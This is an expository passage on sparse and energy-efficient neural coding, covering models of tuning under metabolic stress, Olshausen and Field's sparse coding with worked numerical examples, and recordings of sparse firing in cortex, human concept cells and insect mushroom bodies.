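In *Homeostatic Adaptation of Optimal Population Codes under Metabolic Stress*, Hung, Schwartz and colleagues (2025) built a theory around the mouse result. They assume that each neuron must maintain its average firing rate and that the energy budget limits the height of its tuning curve.

In their model, each neuron has a bell-shaped tuning curve with height *g* and width *w*. If all stimuli are equally common, a fixed average rate keeps *g* × *w* constant, so a lower curve must also be wider. The population's precision, measured by Fisher information, is roughly proportional to *g*/(*w*²*η*), where *η* is the noise level. The height that conveys the most information is proportional to the budget *E*, and the best width is proportional to 1/*E*, which makes precision proportional to *E*³/*η*.

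For the 32% widening in the mice, the height has to fall to 1/1.32, or 76%, of its earlier value. Fisher information then falls to 0.76³, or about 44%, of its earlier value, even if the noise stays the same. The smallest difference between angles that the neurons could detect is proportional to one over the square root of the Fisher information, so it increases by about half. Noise makes the loss larger. Hung and colleagues simulated a neuron with different resting voltages and membrane properties, and for each energy level picked the combination that gave the least noisy firing. Even with these combinations, firing was noisier at lower energy levels.

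Earlier theories that tie energy to firing rates fit the mouse data less well. One type limits the average rate and keeps the width of the curves fixed. It matches the lower peak only if firing drops by 24%, which did not happen in the mice. Another type fixes the maximum rate and lets the curves widen, which raises average firing by 32%. Hung and colleagues also think the experiment is inconsistent with the energy cost used by Wang and colleagues, which depends only on the firing rate.

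Hung and colleagues built part of their model's success into its assumptions. They required the firing rate to stay constant, and they fitted the relation between *E* and actual ATP use so that a 29% saving would produce a 32% widening. The two constraints together do imply that the curves become both lower and wider. The model also predicts how resting voltage and membrane properties should shift in neurons with different firing rates, which experimenters can check. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that the cells may be responding to something unrelated to coding, in which case the theory would need revising.

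A different kind of model, the simulated network in *Shared input and recurrency in neural networks for metabolically efficient information transmission*, supports the same conclusion. Weakening its synapses is a way to adapt to scarce resources, but this leaves more of the noise that neurons share.

### Do neurons save energy by firing less?

When the male mice were short of energy for a few weeks, neurons in their visual cortex maintained their firing rates and saved energy by encoding information less precisely. This is a counterexample to the simplest version of the claim, that a brain short of energy lowers its firing rates.

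This doesn't refute Levy and Baxter's calculation. Food scarcity makes every ATP molecule more valuable, but by itself it doesn't change the ratio between the cost of a spike and the cost of silence. Balasubramanian and colleagues showed that multiplying all costs by the same factor doesn't change which code carries the most information per unit of energy, so on that criterion we would expect the firing rate to stay the same. But if the code has to fit within an energy budget, firing has to fall when the budget shrinks and nothing else can change.

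In the mice, weaker synapses reduced the energy used per spike but added noise. The on-off model can't capture this because it treats *r* as fixed and leaves noise out. The experiment can't settle why cortical rates are low in the first place. The well-fed mice already had the same low rates, which evolution may well have set to save energy. The second claim in the chain, that the energy needed for spikes favours low firing rates, therefore still stands as a claim about how brains are built, but it is much less secure as a description of what neurons do when food runs short.

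### How often, but not for what

An energy cost can influence tuning somewhat. Wang and colleagues compared two ways for a pair of neurons to represent one stimulus. Both neurons can fire more as the stimulus increases (ON-ON), or one can fire more as it increases and the other as it decreases (ON-OFF). The ON-ON pair needs twice the energy to convey the same information, which may help explain why many animals' retinas contain both ON and OFF cells. But they considered only one stimulus dimension and assumed that each neuron's rate only rises or only falls along it, so the result doesn't show how neurons would divide up two features.

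A neuron's firing rate is generally a poor guide to its tuning. In the food-restricted mice, neurons fired as often as before but for a wider range of angles. The on-off model puts no constraint on which pictures a neuron fires for, because both the entropy and the energy depend only on *p*. Suppose there are 100 equally likely pictures and a neuron should fire for 16 of them. There are more than 10¹⁸ ways to choose the 16. One choice might be all the pictures that contain a face, while nearly all the others are arbitrary mixes. All the choices give the same number of bits for the same energy.

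The same problem applies to the whole population, since we could randomly reassign its activity patterns to the pictures, as with the 45 two-neuron patterns earlier, without changing the energy used. To explain a preference for the faces over the jumbles, a theory needs some reason why certain pictures belong together, and the energy used by spikes doesn't provide one.

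## How a sparse code learns features from data

The pictures themselves can provide that reason if the neurons must also be able to reproduce them. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) gave a simulated network the goals of preserving the information in photographs of nature and using few active units to do it. They were testing whether these goals could explain the simple cells of V1, the first visual area of the cortex. A simple cell's receptive field, the part and pattern of the visual scene that drives it, is a small region containing a light or dark bar or edge at one angle. The cell also responds best to bars of roughly one width. Vision researchers call such receptive fields localised, oriented and band-pass.

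### The objective

The input is a small square patch of a photograph, written as a list of pixel values *I*. The model describes it as a weighted sum of dictionary elements, which are themselves small images:

*I* ≈ *a*₁*φ*₁ + *a*₂*φ*₂ + *a*₃*φ*₃ + …

Each element *φᵢ* belongs to one model neuron, and the coefficient *aᵢ* is that neuron's activity. The activities change with every patch, while the dictionary changes only slowly, through learning. Both should make the following quantity as small as possible:

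*E* = |*I* − Σ*aᵢφᵢ*|² + *λ* Σ*S*(*aᵢ*)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, summed over the pixels. The second is a penalty on activity, and *λ* sets its weight relative to the error. Olshausen and Field tried three forms of *S*, |*a*|, log(1 + *a*²) and −e^(−*a*²), with similar results. Each form favours activity concentrated in a few neurons. With |*a*|, the penalty is the sum of the absolute activities (an L1 penalty), so it is 5 for the pattern (5, 0) and 7.07 for (3.54, 3.54), although the squares add up to 25 in both.

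Training alternates between two steps. Inference keeps the dictionary fixed and finds the best activities for each patch. Dictionary learning then uses these activities to adjust the elements slightly and reduce the remaining error.

### One inference by hand

Take a "patch" of only two pixels and a dictionary of three elements, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The third overlaps with both of the others. Let the patch be (3, 4), let *λ* be 1 and use the L1 cost. Several sets of activities describe the patch well:

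| Activities of neurons 1, 2 and 3 | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| (1.5, 2, 2.5) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| (0, 0, 5) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 0, 4.5) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

The last row is the best possible answer. It leaves an error of (0.3, 0.4), which the first two neurons could reduce. But raising the first neuron's activity by a tiny amount *δ* would lower the squared error by only 0.6*δ* and raise the penalty by *δ*. For the second neuron, the squared error would fall by 0.8*δ*, which is also less than the added penalty. Both neurons stay silent, even though each of their elements matches part of the patch, because the third neuron's activity leaves too little error for them to reduce.

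The penalty also makes the one active neuron respond slightly too weakly, at 4.5 instead of 5. A penalty on squared activities would keep all three neurons active. Of all the exact descriptions of this patch, (1.5, 2, 2.5) has the smallest sum of squares.

Dictionary learning changes each element in proportion to the remaining error multiplied by that neuron's activity. Suppose the next patch is (3.2, 4). Inference again activates only the third neuron, now at 4.62, and leaves an error of (0.43, 0.30). The third element moves from (0.6, 0.8) to about (0.606, 0.796) with a learning rate of 0.01 and after being rescaled to its original length. This is slightly closer to the patch's direction. The other two elements don't change because their neurons are silent. Over many patches, each element moves towards a pattern that recurs in the data and that one neuron can often account for alone.

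Training has to limit the length of the elements because doubling an element and halving its activity gives the same reconstruction but halves the L1 penalty on that activity. Without a limit, the elements would keep growing.

### What the network learned from photographs

Olshausen and Field took 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of nature in the American Northwest. They first filtered the photographs, because coarse variations in brightness would otherwise have dominated the error. They started with a dictionary of 192 random elements and trained it on about 400,000 patches, updating it after every hundred.

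The great majority of the elements became localised, oriented and band-pass, and together they covered the range of positions, angles and scales. When Olshausen and Field mapped the neurons' responses with small spots, as a physiologist might, the receptive fields looked much like the elements. The match with real simple cells was good but not exact. The elements responded to stripe widths spanning 1.1 octaves on average (an octave is a doubling), compared with about 1.5 in the cortex. They were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, while the receptive fields of real cells are about twice as long as they are wide.

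Training also made the activities easier to sparsify. Kurtosis is high when most values are near zero and a few are large. At a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance, the kurtosis of the activities rose from 7 to 20.

The edges came from the photographs, because nothing in the penalty favours them. Olshausen and Field also trained the network on artificial images made from a few random pixels, striped gratings or small striped patches, and in each case it recovered the parts they had used.

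A method that uses only pairwise correlations between pixels misses edges and lines. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, produced patterns spread over the whole image patch, most of which don't resemble the receptive fields of any known cells. It produced the same patterns from images with scrambled phases. Scrambling removes the edges but preserves the pairwise correlations. In *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996), Olshausen and Field explain that a line involves a relationship among at least three points, so pairwise correlations can't describe it.

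### Why an overcomplete dictionary needs nonlinear inference

A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more elements than the input has dimensions, like the three elements for two pixels. If the numbers are equal and no element is a mixture of the others, each patch has only one exact description, and a fixed set of weights can compute it. With an overcomplete dictionary, each patch has infinitely many exact descriptions, so we need a rule for choosing among them.

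No linear rule can find the best sparse description of every patch. For the patch (3, 0), the best description uses only the first neuron, at 2.5. For (0, 4), it uses only the second, at 3.5. A linear rule that gets both right must describe their sum, (3, 4), as (2.5, 3.5, 0), but the best description is (0, 0, 4.5), which uses only the third neuron. A neuron's response therefore has to depend on which other elements could explain the same input.

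Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, proposed that this could explain why the responses of real simple cells are not quite linear. Zhu and Rozell (2013), in *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding*, extended the idea to stimuli outside a cell's receptive field, which don't drive the cell by themselves but change how it responds to stimuli inside. They reproduced a wide variety of these effects with a single sparse coding model.

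Dictionaries in the brain may be very overcomplete. *Efficient Sparse Coding in Early Sensory Processing* (Lörincz, Palotai and Szirtes, 2012) cites estimates of 25 output fibres for every input fibre in the cat's primary visual cortex, and between 12 and 500 in the macaque's. Most models find the best code only up to a ratio of about eight outputs per input. Searching for the smallest set of active neurons quickly becomes impossible, since there are about 2 × 10²⁵ ways to choose 10 neurons out of 1,536. The L1 cost makes the search manageable because small improvements lead to the best value of *E*, but the resulting code does not always have the fewest active neurons.

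Engineers who look for features inside artificial networks face the same difficulty. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) report in *From superposition to sparse codes* that sparse autoencoders, which replace the search with a single quick pass, cannot recover the features as well as full sparse inference.

### Inference by inhibition

Neurons can carry out the search by suppressing each other. In 2008 Christopher Rozell and three colleagues, including Olshausen, published the locally competitive algorithm, a circuit that does this. Olshausen, in *Sparse coding via thresholding and local competition in neural circuits*, describes it as a dynamical system of many neuron-like elements working in parallel, in which thresholds create competition between them. Each neuron has an internal voltage *u*, which changes as

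d*uᵢ*/d*t* = *bᵢ* − *uᵢ* − Σ*Cᵢⱼaⱼ*  (summed over the other neurons *j*)

Here *bᵢ* measures how well the neuron's element matches the patch, and *Cᵢⱼ* is the overlap between elements *i* and *j*. With the L1 cost, and for positive voltages, the neuron's output *aᵢ* is the amount by which *uᵢ* exceeds the threshold *λ*/2.

In the example, the three neurons receive inputs of 3, 4 and 5, and the threshold is 0.5. At first all three become active. The third gradually suppresses the other two, and once its output reaches 4.5, it subtracts 0.6 × 4.5 = 2.7 from the first neuron's input and 0.8 × 4.5 = 3.6 from the second's. Their voltages end at 0.3 and 0.4, below the threshold, which gives the solution in the last row of the table. This takes about twenty times as long as one neuron would need to respond by itself. If the neurons used spikes, the first two would also use energy by firing some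 before falling silent. Lörincz and colleagues point out that slow searches can increase the metabolic energy a code uses in this way.

A biological version of the circuit also has to learn its connections. In *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011) objected that the locally competitive algorithm sets the inhibition between two neurons equal to the overlap of their receptive fields, so a synapse would need information about changes in receptive fields throughout the network. Olshausen and Field's learning rule has a similar problem, because the error it uses depends on every neuron's activity.

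Zylberberg and colleagues built a network of spiking neurons in which each connection changes based only on the activity at its two ends. Neurons that tend to fire together develop stronger inhibition between them. Each neuron raises its threshold when it fires above a target rate and lowers it when it fires below that rate. The connections from the image strengthen when pixel and neuron are active together, and a correction keeps them from growing without limit.

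They trained 1,536 of these neurons on patches of 256 pixels. The neurons fired an average of 75 spikes in total per patch, about one for every 20 neurons, and a weighted sum of the spikes could approximately reconstruct the patch. The receptive fields included small round spots, striped patches and long edge detectors, the same variety as in recordings from macaque V1. Olshausen and Field's original network had not matched this variety. Neurons with similar receptive fields also learned to inhibit each other strongly, so the network learned roughly the arrangement that the locally competitive algorithm assumes.

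The model still simplifies the cortex. Its neurons inhibit each other directly, whereas excitatory cells in the cortex do so through separate inhibitory cells, and it switches between inference and learning in a way that real neurons may not. But it shows that learning a sparse code requires only information that a synapse could have.

### An energy bill or a belief about the world

The penalty can be read as a measure of energy use. If *aᵢ* is a firing rate, then *λ* sets how much extra reconstruction error the code will accept to avoid a spike. Lörincz and colleagues explicitly adopt this reading. They start from the fact that spikes use a lot of metabolic energy and argue that sparse coding controls energy use directly by limiting the number of active units.

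The same formula also follows from assumptions that have nothing to do with energy. Suppose that rare, independent causes in the world produce each image, and that random noise with variance *σ*² is then added to every pixel. Let the probability of each cause having strength *a* be proportional to e^(−*βS*(*a*)), which peaks at zero. This is the prior, the probability of a cause before anyone has seen the image. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of causes given the image is proportional to

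e^(−|*I* − Σ*aᵢφᵢ*|²/2*σ*²) × e^(−*β*Σ*S*(*aᵢ*))

The most probable causes minimize the negative logarithm of this expression. Multiplying that negative logarithm by 2*σ*² gives *E*, with *λ* = 2*σ*²*β*. The hand-worked example's *λ* = 1 would correspond to a noise variance of 1 and *β* = 0.5. On this reading, a neuron stays silent because its cause is probably absent, and the network would find the same features even if spikes used no energy.

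Olshausen and Field's explanation is closer to the second reading. In their 1996 paper, they justify sparseness as a way to make the neurons' activities more independent and so reveal the structure of images. They also mention that the penalty can be interpreted as a prior, and credit George Harpur with pointing this out. Olshausen then developed this interpretation in full in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes* (1996), treating dictionary learning as a search for the elements that make the observed images most probable. *Sparse coding of sensory inputs* (2004), by Olshausen and Field, lists saving energy as the last of four possible advantages, after greater storage capacity in associative memories, making the structure of natural signals explicit, and making complex data easier to read out.

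### Other objectives with similar results

Edge-like filters may be weak evidence for sparse coding, because other objectives also produce them. The best-known alternative is independent component analysis, which learns filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible. Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski derived a version of it in 1995 by maximising the information that a network's outputs carry about its inputs. Olshausen and Field themselves wrote in 1996 that objectives such as independence might well give similar results.

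Olshausen replies that the two methods solve essentially the same problem. With no noise and as many dictionary elements as input dimensions, each image has only one possible set of coefficients. The best dictionary is then the one that makes these coefficients most probable under the prior, and the learning rule for finding it is exactly Bell and Sejnowski's. The shape of their network's built-in response curve serves as the prior.

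The reply is a convincing defence of sparse coding, but it doesn't support the energy explanation. Bell and Sejnowski reached the same rule by maximising information, without penalising activity, so the filters can't be evidence that a penalty on spikes shaped them.

Even changing the visual input may not separate closely related models. *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* (Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill, 2013) applied three sparse coding models to six conditions in which animals were raised with abnormal vision. All three matched the changes in the animals' receptive fields about equally well. Overcomplete codes, which have more outputs than input dimensions, are better for telling sparse coding from Bell and Sejnowski's method. In that method the extra outputs drop out, so overlapping elements don't compete, and it can't explain nonlinear responses that depend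 on such competition.

### What would tell the two readings apart

Both readings can be true, in which case their penalties add. With the L1 cost, a *λ* of 1 could consist of 0.7 for the rarity of causes and 0.3 for energy, but any other split with the same total would give the same answer at inference. To tell the two parts apart, an experiment would have to change one without changing the other.

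One possible test is to make the images noisier. If the noise variance rises from 1 to 4, *λ* also rises from 1 to 4 under the prior reading, and the third neuron's best activity for the patch (3, 4) falls from 4.5 to 3. With a fixed energy penalty per spike, it would stay at 4.5. But noise also changes how much a spike is worth in the energy models described earlier, so a drop in activity would not show which reading is right. A cleaner test would be to make one feature more common in an animal's surroundings. Olshausen suggested that each neuron could have its own *β*, adjusted to fit the data. A common feature would then carry a smaller penalty, whereas the energy a spike uses doesn't depend on how common its feature is.

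If *λ*, the penalty on firing, tracked an animal's current energy supply, neurons should fire less in hungry mice. In Padamsey and colleagues' experiment on male mice, they did not. This is evidence against a penalty that changes from week to week, but not against a fixed one.

The energy a neuron uses for spikes is nearly proportional to their number, which fits a penalty of |*a*| but not log(1 + *a*²). With the logarithm, raising a neuron's activity from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to the penalty, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 0.21. Since the choice of penalty made little difference to the learned elements, the result doesn't seem to depend on how accurately the penalty reflects energy use.

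The usual penalty also covers only the spikes of the excitatory neurons that represent the image, although the inhibitory neurons that suppress them use energy too, as Alreja, Nemenman and Rozell (2022) note in *Constrained brain volume in an efficient coding model*. They therefore calculated the energy use of the whole network separately. In a model with 1,200 neurons, energy use was lowest at nearly the same mix of cells that gave the most accurate reconstructions, about 6.5 excitatory neurons for each inhibitory one. Sparse coding and low energy use went together in that model, but this could not be determined from the penalty alone.

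Of the two readings, only the energy cost gives a reason for each cause to have its own neuron. The prior describes causes in the world and doesn't require one neuron for each. Olshausen and Field's model simply assigns every coefficient to its own neuron. A brain could instead rotate the activities of the second and third neurons by 45 degrees, turning (0, 0, 4.5) into (0, 3.18, 3.18). The estimated causes would be the same, so the prior doesn't favor either version. An energy cost proportional to firing favors the unrotated version, because the rotation raises total activity from 4.5 to 6.36.

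## How sparsely neurons fire in the brain

Physiologists have recorded from the cortex of rats, mice and monkeys, from memory areas in human patients, and from the smell centres of insects. They usually find that only a small minority of neurons respond strongly to any one input. Estimates for the cortex range from about one neuron in 200 to one in 20, and differences in counting methods probably explain much of that range.

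### How to measure sparseness

Many studies use a measure that goes back to Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls in 1991. Alreja and colleagues, who compared the energy use of different mixes of cells in a model of the visual cortex, use this version:

*S* = (1 − (mean of *a*)²/(mean of *a*²)) / (1 − 1/*N*)

Here *a* stands for the firing rates of *N* neurons in response to one input. *S* is 0 if all the neurons fire at the same rate and 1 if only one of them fires. Suppose ten neurons could respond to a picture in either of these ways:

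| Response | Spikes per second | Mean | Mean of squares | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 20, 10 and eight zeros | 3 | 50 | 0.91 |
| Dense | 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 | 3 | 10.2 | 0.13 |

Both responses contain 30 spikes per second. Doubling every firing rate would double the number of spikes but leave *S* unchanged, so a high *S* is not evidence of low energy use. The same formula gives lifetime sparseness if *a* stands for one neuron's responses to *N* different pictures.

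*S* is sensitive to background firing. If every neuron in the sparse response fired 5 more spikes per second, *S* would drop from 0.91 to 0.43, even though the same two neurons would still fire faster than the rest by the same amount.

Random firing alone can also produce a high *S*. If every neuron in a large population fires at the same average rate with Poisson noise, *S* is about 1/(1 + *m*), where *m* is the average number of spikes per neuron in the counting window. At 2 spikes per second, a one-second window gives 0.33 and a 100-millisecond window gives 0.83, even though no neuron responds more to one input than to another. Alreja and colleagues used 100-millisecond windows for real recordings, and warn that shorter windows give higher values.

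Measured sparseness also depends on which cells the researchers record. Alreja and colleagues compare two calcium-imaging studies of mouse V1. One recorded only excitatory neurons and found an *S* of 0.81. The other found values between 0.45 and 0.55, but it didn't select by cell type, so it probably included inhibitory neurons, which fire faster. Alreja and colleagues also mention a recording from ferret V1 with an *S* of 0.42, but its signals mixed the spikes of several cells, which probably made the firing look denser than it was.

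Alreja and colleagues analysed public recordings from V1 in mice, monkeys and a cat. Their model predicts sparser firing in species with more excitatory neurons for each inhibitory one. Mice have a higher ratio than cats and monkeys, and their V1 neurons did fire more sparsely during films of nature. But the data came from 56 mice, two or three monkeys and only one cat. The cat and monkeys were also under much deeper anaesthesia than the mice, though Alreja and colleagues expect that this made the firing in those animals sparser, which would have hidden part of the difference.

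### Recordings from the cortex

In 2000, William Vinje and Jack Gallant recorded from V1 neurons in awake macaques that were looking at natural scenes or at films that imitated what the eye sees as it moves around a scene. When the picture extended beyond a neuron's receptive field, the neuron became more selective, and pairs of neurons responded less alike. Zhu and Rozell later showed that competition between neurons in a sparse coding model can produce effects like these. But studies of this type recorded neurons individually, so researchers had to infer the population's activity from the selectivity of single cells.

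Later studies came closer to counting the active neurons. In *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008) pressed a glass pipette against one cell at a time in awake rats and played the same sounds for each cell. In *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons*, Yoshida and Ohki (2020) used calcium imaging. A fluorescent indicator brightens as calcium enters an active cell, so a microscope can follow hundreds of neurons at once. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used the same method in monkeys in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer*.

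| Study | Neurons | What counted as active | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hromádka and colleagues | 145 in the auditory cortex of 24 awake rats | more than 20 spikes per second above baseline, in a 50-millisecond window | under 5% |
| Yoshida and Ohki | about 560 at a time in V1 of 14 anaesthetised mice | a statistically significant rise in brightness of more than 10% | 2.5% |
| Tang and colleagues | 1,225 and 982 in V1 of two awake macaques | more than half of the neuron's own highest response | 0.49% and 0.42% |

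The thresholds differ so much that the tenfold gap between the top and bottom rows doesn't show that neurons respond more sparsely to images in monkeys than to sounds in rats. Tang and colleagues compared each response with the neuron's highest response to any of 2,250 images. Adding images can only raise that maximum, which makes the threshold harder to reach. They also showed each image only about three times, so the averages are noisy, and the highest of the 2,250 probably overstates the neuron's true peak.

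In Yoshida and Ohki's results, the share of neurons counted as active depends heavily on the threshold. Only 2.5% of the neurons passed it for a given image, yet the population sparseness *S* was just 0.36. If the other 97.5% had been silent, *S* would have been above 0.97. Many neurons below the threshold must therefore have had some measured response, from either weak firing or noise in the recording.

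Those weak responses do help identify what the monkey is seeing. Tang and colleagues trained a decoder to pick out which of the 2,250 images was being shown, a task where guessing would be right 0.04% of the time. With all the neurons' responses, the decoder was right 54% of the time in one monkey and 38% in the other. When they set everything except the strongest 0.5% of responses to zero, accuracy fell to 28% and 21%, still well above chance. The decoder needed the strongest 30% to 40% of responses to come within 1% of its full performance.

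Yoshida and Ohki got a different answer when they reconstructed the images themselves. About 20 neurons gave the best reconstruction, and adding less responsive ones made it slightly worse. The reconstructions were rough, with a typical pixel correlation of 0.33 with the original, so they might have missed fine detail in the weak responses. The set of active neurons varied a good deal between showings of the same image, but the reconstruction stayed nearly the same because neurons with overlapping receptive fields substituted for each other.

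Tang and colleagues report that the average neuron responded strongly to 0.49% of the images in one monkey and 0.41% in the other. These values almost exactly match the average shares of neurons active for each image, as they must, because both averages divide the number of strong responses by the number of neurons times the number of images. The match therefore doesn't show that lifetime and population sparseness go together, since a few neurons that responded to everything could have produced the same averages. Better evidence is that most of the neurons responded strongly to at least one image and few responded to many. Yoshida and Ohki likewise found that 85% of their neurons responded to at least one of 200 images.

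Half of the rat neurons didn't respond to any sound that Hromádka and colleagues tested, and many of the others were broadly tuned to pitch. The population response was still sparse, with few neurons active at once, because so many neurons were unresponsive and because responses were usually small and often brief.

The rats' neurons also fired at very unequal rates before any sound began. The median was 2.8 spikes per second and the mean 4.9, and 23 of the 145 neurons produced half of all the spikes. The rates fitted a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve. A lognormal distribution with this median and mean has an *S* of about 0.67, so the population would count as fairly sparse even in silence. The seven most responsive neurons had narrow spikes, which are typical of inhibitory cells. Part of the measured sparseness therefore seems to reflect lasting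 differences between neurons and has little to do with what each one represents.

### Concept cells

The best-known evidence for selective neurons comes from people. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from eight patients with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. The electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. The patients looked at pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects.

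The electrodes picked up 993 units. About a third were single neurons, and the rest mixed the spikes of several neurons. Of the 993, 132 responded to at least one picture, and these responded to an average of 2.8% of the pictures they were tested with. One unit in the hippocampus responded to all seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself and to none of the other 80 pictures. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. Altogether, 51 units responded consistently to different pictures of the same person or thing. Researchers now call such neurons concept cells.

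Quian Quiroga and colleagues warned against concluding that each of these neurons stands for one person. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people or things. They also pointed out that finding an effective picture in a session of about half an hour would be very unlikely if only one thing in the world could make the neuron fire. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, a 2021 review, the Jennifer Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

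Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, used the point about luck to estimate what share of all the things a person can recognise a unit responds to. They assumed that a unit either responds or doesn't, and that this share is the same for every unit. They calculated how likely their recordings would be for each possible share, then used Bayes' rule to find which shares were most probable. For 1,425 units in 11 patients, the share was most likely between 0.2% and 1%, with an average estimate of 0.54%.

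By one estimate, the two medial temporal lobes contain around a billion neurons, so one familiar face would activate about 5 million of them, or 0.5%. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things, each neuron would respond to between 50 and 150 of them. In the earlier example of the two-neuron patterns, each neuron responded to nine inputs that need not have anything in common. Concept cells could also respond to unrelated things, so a cell that responds to Jennifer Aniston might respond to many others too.

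The estimate fits the data only partly. If each unit responds to 0.54% of pictures, it has a 38% chance of responding to at least one of 88, so about 16 units should respond in a typical session with 42 units. The actual average was 8, although nearly as many pictures as expected caused a response. The units probably differ more than the model allows, with some responding to none of the pictures and others being less selective than average. But the model in which each neuron represents only one thing fits much worse. If every unit responded to one of 10,000 things, only about one session in three would have any responsive units. The researchers chose faces and places the patients knew, which raises the odds of a response, but this choice would have to raise them about twentyfold to match the recordings.

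A concept cell's selectivity also depends on what the person is doing. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, asked patients to compare pictures. When the patient had to compare a picture with a neuron's preferred concept, 33 of 61 concept neurons fired after a delay, even though they did not normally respond to that picture. An experiment that only shows pictures would miss these responses and make the neurons look more selective than they are during such comparisons.

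Broad categories seem to involve many more neurons than individual people do. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2025) reports on 721 hippocampal neurons from patients who had to remember pictures from five categories. In an earlier version of the study, an average of 19% to 28% of the neurons contributed nothing to a decoder for a given category, so most contributed something, but each only for a small part of the time. A decoder can use very small differences in firing, so these shares are not comparable with the 0.54% for strong responses.

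### Odours in the mushroom body

In insects, researchers can change how sparsely neurons fire and see how behaviour changes. Odours first activate projection neurons, which pass the signal to Kenyon cells in the mushroom body, a brain structure insects use to learn about smells. In 2002, Javier Perez-Orive and colleagues found that an odour activated a large share of the projection neurons in locusts but only a small share of the Kenyon cells. *A single GABAergic neuron mediates feedback of odor-evoked signals in the mushroom body of larval Drosophila*, which cites their work, puts a Kenyon cell's response at only about 1 to 10 spikes.

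Fruit flies show the same contrast. *Olfactory Representations by Drosophila Mushroom Body Neurons* attributes it partly to the Kenyon cells' excitatory inputs, which fade so quickly that they have little time to add up.

Inhibition also keeps Kenyon cell activity sparse. On each side of a fly's brain, a single large neuron called APL receives signals from the Kenyon cells and inhibits them. Lin, Bygrave and colleagues (2014) interrupted this loop in *Sparse, Decorrelated Odor Coding in the Mushroom Body Enhances Learned Odor Discrimination*. The Kenyon cells then responded less sparsely, and their responses to different odours became more alike. The flies could still learn to tell very different odours apart, but not similar ones.

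A small calculation shows why overlap would make a fly confuse two odours. A fly has roughly 2,000 Kenyon cells on each side of its brain. If two odours activate cells independently and each activates 5% of them, each odour activates 100 cells, and they share about 5. If each activates 40%, each odour activates 800 cells, and they share about 320. When a fly learns that one odour predicts a shock, the connections from the cells activated by that odour change. The other odour would then activate 5% of the changed connections in the first case and 40% in the second. Similar odours share more cells than independent ones do, so a fly should confuse them first.

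The experiment is direct evidence that inhibition which makes firing sparse helps an animal. The result fits Barlow's later argument that sparse codes make learning more reliable, and it doesn't depend on energy. The experiment can't completely isolate the effect of sparseness, because interrupting the loop changed the number of active cells and the similarity of their responses at the same time.

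More inhibition isn't always better, either. *A single GABAergic neuron* describes other work on adult flies in which reducing APL's inhibitory transmitter improved ordinary odour learning but made flies worse at relearning when the experimenters swapped the roles of the two odours. *Functional architecture of reward learning in mushroom body extrinsic neurons of larval Drosophila* reports that fly larvae that had to learn about only one odour performed worse both when APL was much less active than normal and when it was strongly driven. Too much inhibition might impair learning by silencing the Kenyon cells altogether.

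Besides switching weak cells off, APL may even out activity in the calyx, the region where the Kenyon cells receive their input. Prisco, Deimel and colleagues (2021) concluded this in *The anterior paired lateral neuron normalizes odour-evoked activity in the Drosophila mushroom body calyx*.

### What electrodes and microscopes miss

An ordinary electrode detects nearby neurons by their spikes, so it misses any neuron that never fires during the recording session. In 2006, Shy Shoham, Daniel O'Connor and Ronen Segev asked in a paper's title whether neuroscience has a "dark matter" problem of this kind. Waydo and colleagues give an example from the rat hippocampus, where a tetrode, a bundle of four fine wires, has 120 to 140 neurons within range, but researchers typically identify 1 to 5 units per electrode.

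This could greatly lower the estimates for concept cells. If the electrodes in the patients detected only 5 of every 130 nearby neurons, and the others never responded to anything, the average share of things a neuron responds to would fall from 0.54% to about 0.02%. Waydo and colleagues therefore treat their figure as an upper limit. But they also considered that it might be too low, since some of the unresponsive units they recorded may have nothing to do with recognising things. Leaving out half of the unresponsive units raised the estimate to 0.9%.

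Hromádka and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using a glass pipette and finding each cell by the change in electrical resistance when the pipette touched it. Quiet cells therefore had about the same chance of being included as busy ones. The team found fewer nearly silent neurons than predicted by the exponential distribution reported in earlier studies, which is evidence against a large, undetected majority of nearly silent neurons in that area. However, they counted only cells that fired at least once, because otherwise they could not be sure a cell was a neuron.

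Calcium imaging can show cells that hardly ever fire, but it may miss single spikes, because one spike changes the brightness only slightly. Tang and colleagues had shown that their indicator's signal grew steadily with firing rates between 10 and 150 spikes per second, but many cortical responses are below that range. A neuron that fired two extra spikes in response to an image could look silent in imaging, though an electrode would have recorded both. Imaging therefore tends to make the cortex look sparser than it is, while ordinary electrodes tend to make it look denser.

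The basic finding holds despite both biases. The pipette recordings can detect single spikes and are much less likely to miss quiet cells, and they still showed strong responses in under 5% of neurons.

### The case against sparse coding in the cortex

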